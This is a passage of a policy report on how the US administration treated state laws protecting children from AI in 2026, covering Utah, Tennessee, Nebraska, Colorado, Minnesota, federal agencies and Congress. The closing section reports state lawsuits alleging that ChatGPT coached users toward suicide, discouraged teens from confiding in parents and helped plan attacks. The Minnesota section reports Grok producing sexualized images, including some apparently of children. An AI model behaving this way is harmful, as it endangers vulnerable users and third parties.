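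A federal lawsuit against a child-safety law would break the promise outright. Putting such a law on Commerce's list, or making a grant conditional on not enforcing it, would break the broader version that Sacks gave at the ceremony. The absence of lawsuits would be weaker evidence that the promise was being kept, because an administration that wants a few winnable cases would probably leave most child-safety laws alone at first, whatever it thought of them. It also has little reason ever to attack a ban on abuse material. Laws that protect children by imposing costs on AI companies are a better test, particularly if they also contain the transparency duties that Sacks dislikes, because officials have to decide whether to treat them as child protection or as AI regulation.

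Pressure on legislators before a bill passes is harder to judge. When the White House opposed a Utah bill in early 2026, an op-ed in Deseret News (2026) called the earlier assurance "misleading". MacKenzie wrote in *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the pressure came "despite promises" to leave such legislation untouched. Opposing a child-safety bill is certainly "pushing back", which Sacks said at the ceremony the administration would not do, but it is not a court challenge to a state law, which is what he ruled out when he talked to Hewitt.

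## What federal officials did about child-protection laws in 2026

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a 9 January memo, according to S&P Global. But the first reported federal move against a state measure on AI and children came from the White House, which targeted a pending Utah bill.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had argued in December that only Congress could guarantee the states' needs, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. He told KUER that the death of Adam Raine had inspired it (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). The bill combined child protection with general transparency rules. It would have required large AI companies to assess "catastrophic risks" as well as harms to children, publish plans for public safety and child protection, and report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office.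 It also included civil penalties and whistleblower protections. A House committee supported it unanimously.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), stating that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo gave no legal reason for this opposition. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader. Two months earlier, the list in section 8(b) had "seriously" decreased his concerns. White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and, according to a source, offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

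Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand such concerns. National security is a more plausible reason to object to the rules on catastrophic risk than to a plan for protecting children. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted the national security explanation because Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on Nvidia chip exports to China.

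Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, replied at a governors' summit in Washington that regulation should be left to the states. He said he could accept leaving companies alone when they develop a model to compete with China, but would step in over "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and that the Supreme Court would back him. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that they cited the order's child-safety clause and described laws on transparency and "youth safeguards" as a targeted response to the concerns it recognizes.

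The bill had stalled in the House in early February, around the time the White House began calling Fiefia and before the memo arrived. It was still on hold on 26 February, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (Cabrera, 2026). Schultz said the House would keep studying it.

He was far more positive about another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which had already passed the House. It would require chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a human, and would forbid content that promotes suicide or sexual behavior to them. Cabrera reported no White House objection to that bill. This suggests that the administration opposed rules for AI developers that happened to include child protection, rather than child protection itself. The word "unfixable" is harder to explain this way, because if officials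 had objected only to the rules on catastrophic risk, they could have asked Fiefia to remove them.

### The legislative recommendation of 20 March

On 20 March, the White House published the recommendation required by section 8, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to require age verification on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also says Congress should not stop states from enforcing "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, which states could still apply to AI-generated images.

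The section on preemption asks Congress to displace "state AI laws that impose undue burdens". It then makes an exception for "laws of general applicability", which states could still use against companies that develop AI and people who use it. These include "particular laws to protect children". It also lists three things states should not be able to do:

- regulate AI development
- unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it
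- penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

Kraus (2026) argued in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, on Lawfare, that the recommendation may protect less than the order promised. "General applicability" may exclude laws that single out AI. If so, states could keep enforcing a general ban on abuse material against people who use AI, but Congress could preempt child-safety laws written for AI. Section 8(b) of the order had told the advisers not to propose preempting such laws. Kraus contrasted the recommendation with a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would preserve any state child-safety law stronger than its own rules.

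Kraus called his reading only one interpretation, but it is more natural than the reply the White House could make, that "particular laws to protect children" means specific child-safety laws, including those about AI. The phrase introduces examples of generally applicable laws, and the document uses "generally applicable" again in its section on children. Kraus's reading also matches what Sacks wrote on X before the signing, when he promised only that preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws. On that reading, the exception would not protect a companion-chatbot law such as California's SB 243, which would survive only if Congress decided that it imposed no undue burden.

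Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, suggested an even broader use of preemption. In response to a New York bill on chatbots that practice professions without a license, he indicated that the administration would preempt state laws "banning particular verticals". Kraus noted that Nevada and Illinois already ban unlicensed therapy by chatbots. Those laws also protect adults, so they raise the same question as SB 243 about whether they count as child-safety laws.

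### Bills in Nebraska and Tennessee

The White House next turned to two Republican bills that originally resembled HB 286: Tennessee's SB 2171, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and Nebraska's LB 1083, on transparency and risk management. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* reported that officials had spoken to lawmakers in both states to push for changes. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee on 7 April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The bill would no longer regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer and would cover "only chatbots," he said. Nebraska's legislators narrowed their bill in the same way.

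Some of Axios's sources considered the calls inappropriate pressure, while another described them as part of broader talks about the president's priorities. Either way, the result in Tennessee supports the more generous interpretation of what happened in Utah. The White House wanted to remove rules for developers of the most advanced models but accepted rules for chatbots, which contain most of the child-safety provisions. But it still asked a state to cut back a bill with child protection in its title. At the signing ceremony, Sacks had said "we're not pushing back on that" without distinguishing between types of child-safety law.

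### The Colorado lawsuit

The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on 24 April, when it moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Colorado's law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring, and was not about child safety. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, the department objected in particular to an exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The law was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order.

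Seven weeks later, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published by ABC News, that the White House had given "no indication" of carrying out its threat to challenge a state's AI law in court or withhold money. This appears to conflict with the Colorado case. In *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the department's complaint cites the December order, so the case was clearly connected to the policy.

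The report is accurate only in a narrow sense. The department had joined a company's case instead of starting one, and it had not told Axios whether the intervention was part of the task force's work. By June there was also little left to dispute, because Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement for the law on 14 May, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud, but the Colorado case did not test the part about children.

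### Minnesota's nudification ban

The case that comes closest to a federal challenge to a child-safety law concerns Minnesota's ban on nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a nude or sexualized one. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to create a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original does not show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

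xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because it has no exceptions for consent, parody or artistic expression. It also objected that a company is liable whenever a user manages to make a forbidden image, whether or not the company knew or intended it.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban. Such a statement lets the department give a court its views without becoming a party. The department argued that the state law goes further than federal laws on the same harm, which punish only knowing conduct, exempt matters of public concern and cover images of adults only when the person shown did not consent. It said Minnesota's law might cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while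 federal law would not. It also cited Trump's executive orders on a single national standard for AI and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* has the fullest account.

But the department did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law, and it said it shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery. Headlines that described it as backing xAI, such as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, were right about which side the arguments helped, but they made the filing sound more like a federal lawsuit than it was. Gizmodo reported that the department had not explicitly asked for an injunction.

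Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue, nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), so the ruling does little to settle whether the ban is constitutional.

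xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted the injunction that Frank had refused and put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so nobody outside the court can tell whether the department's filing made a difference. What suspended the law was a company's lawsuit under the First Amendment, which xAI could have brought if Trump had never signed the order.

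Whether the department broke Sacks's promise depends partly on whether the ban is a child-safety law. Minnesota has presented it at least partly as one. The first sentence of the state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* mentions the child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate. When Ellison asked the judge to dismiss the case, he said the law focuses on child and revenge pornography, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit* (2026).

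The ban also protects every identifiable adult, and it may mostly help adults. Ellison's office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000, or less than 1%, appeared to show children. The department's reported criticisms of the ban also mostly concern adults, such as those who consent or who make images of themselves. Minnesota could still fairly claim that the ban qualifies, because the order's phrase "relating to" is broad. If xAI wins its case outright, children and adults will both lose the ban's protection, although federal and state laws against child sexual abuse material will still apply.

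The March recommendation could also affect the ban. The ban holds companies responsible for what their users make, and the White House had asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for third parties' unlawful conduct. If Congress passed such a rule, a court would have to decide how far it applied to images that users could lawfully make.

### Commerce, the FTC and Congress

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws and its conditions on BEAD broadband money were due on 11 March, as was the FTC's policy statement. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported that none of the three had appeared by 24 April. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast described the main attempts of the past year to override state AI laws as the order, the March recommendation and a proposed agency statement. It did not mention a Commerce list, so no child-safety law is known to have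 been on one.

The BEAD conditions depend on that list. In March the agency that runs the program postponed its guidance on the non-deployment funds, including which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to review comments and hear again from state officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in April to finish within two months, but Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026) reported that there was still no guidance in late June. There is no public record of a state losing broadband money over a child-safety law, though states that did not know what would disqualify them may still have been cautious.

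The FTC has gone further, but not against child-safety laws. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's original AI act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

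Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws either. The bills and negotiations treated child safety in different ways:

- In June a House draft proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- The same month, the White House was negotiating to trade preemption for federal laws on children's online safety and age verification, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*.
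- In September Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it expressly preserves protections for minors.

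The last of these is closest to the order's child-safety clause, but it would not settle what happens to a bill like HB 286. Utah's rules on catastrophic risk and incident reporting would probably be preempted, while its requirement for a child-protection plan might survive. One of the act's sponsors, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, has since called for letting stronger state laws stand. Her party takes control of the House in January, which makes it less likely that Congress will override state child-safety rules.

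### New state laws and lawsuits

States kept regulating AI throughout the year. The Associated Press found in June that a growing number of states, both Republican-led and Democratic-led, were restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children. California's SB 1119 followed in September. Illinois legislators, including nearly all the Republicans, passed a bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers. That bill is much closer to the kind of law the White House had opposed in Utah. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

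On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of coaching people to commit suicide or hurt others. Arizona claims that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Florida had already sued the company in June.

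These lawsuits use the kind of generally applicable law that Sacks and the March recommendation said states could keep enforcing. They show that states can act against AI companies over harm to children without passing a law about AI, but they do not test whether the administration will tolerate such laws. Some of the states' claims are that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, and the recommendation's federal rule against penalizing developers for other people's crimes could give OpenAI a defense to those claims.
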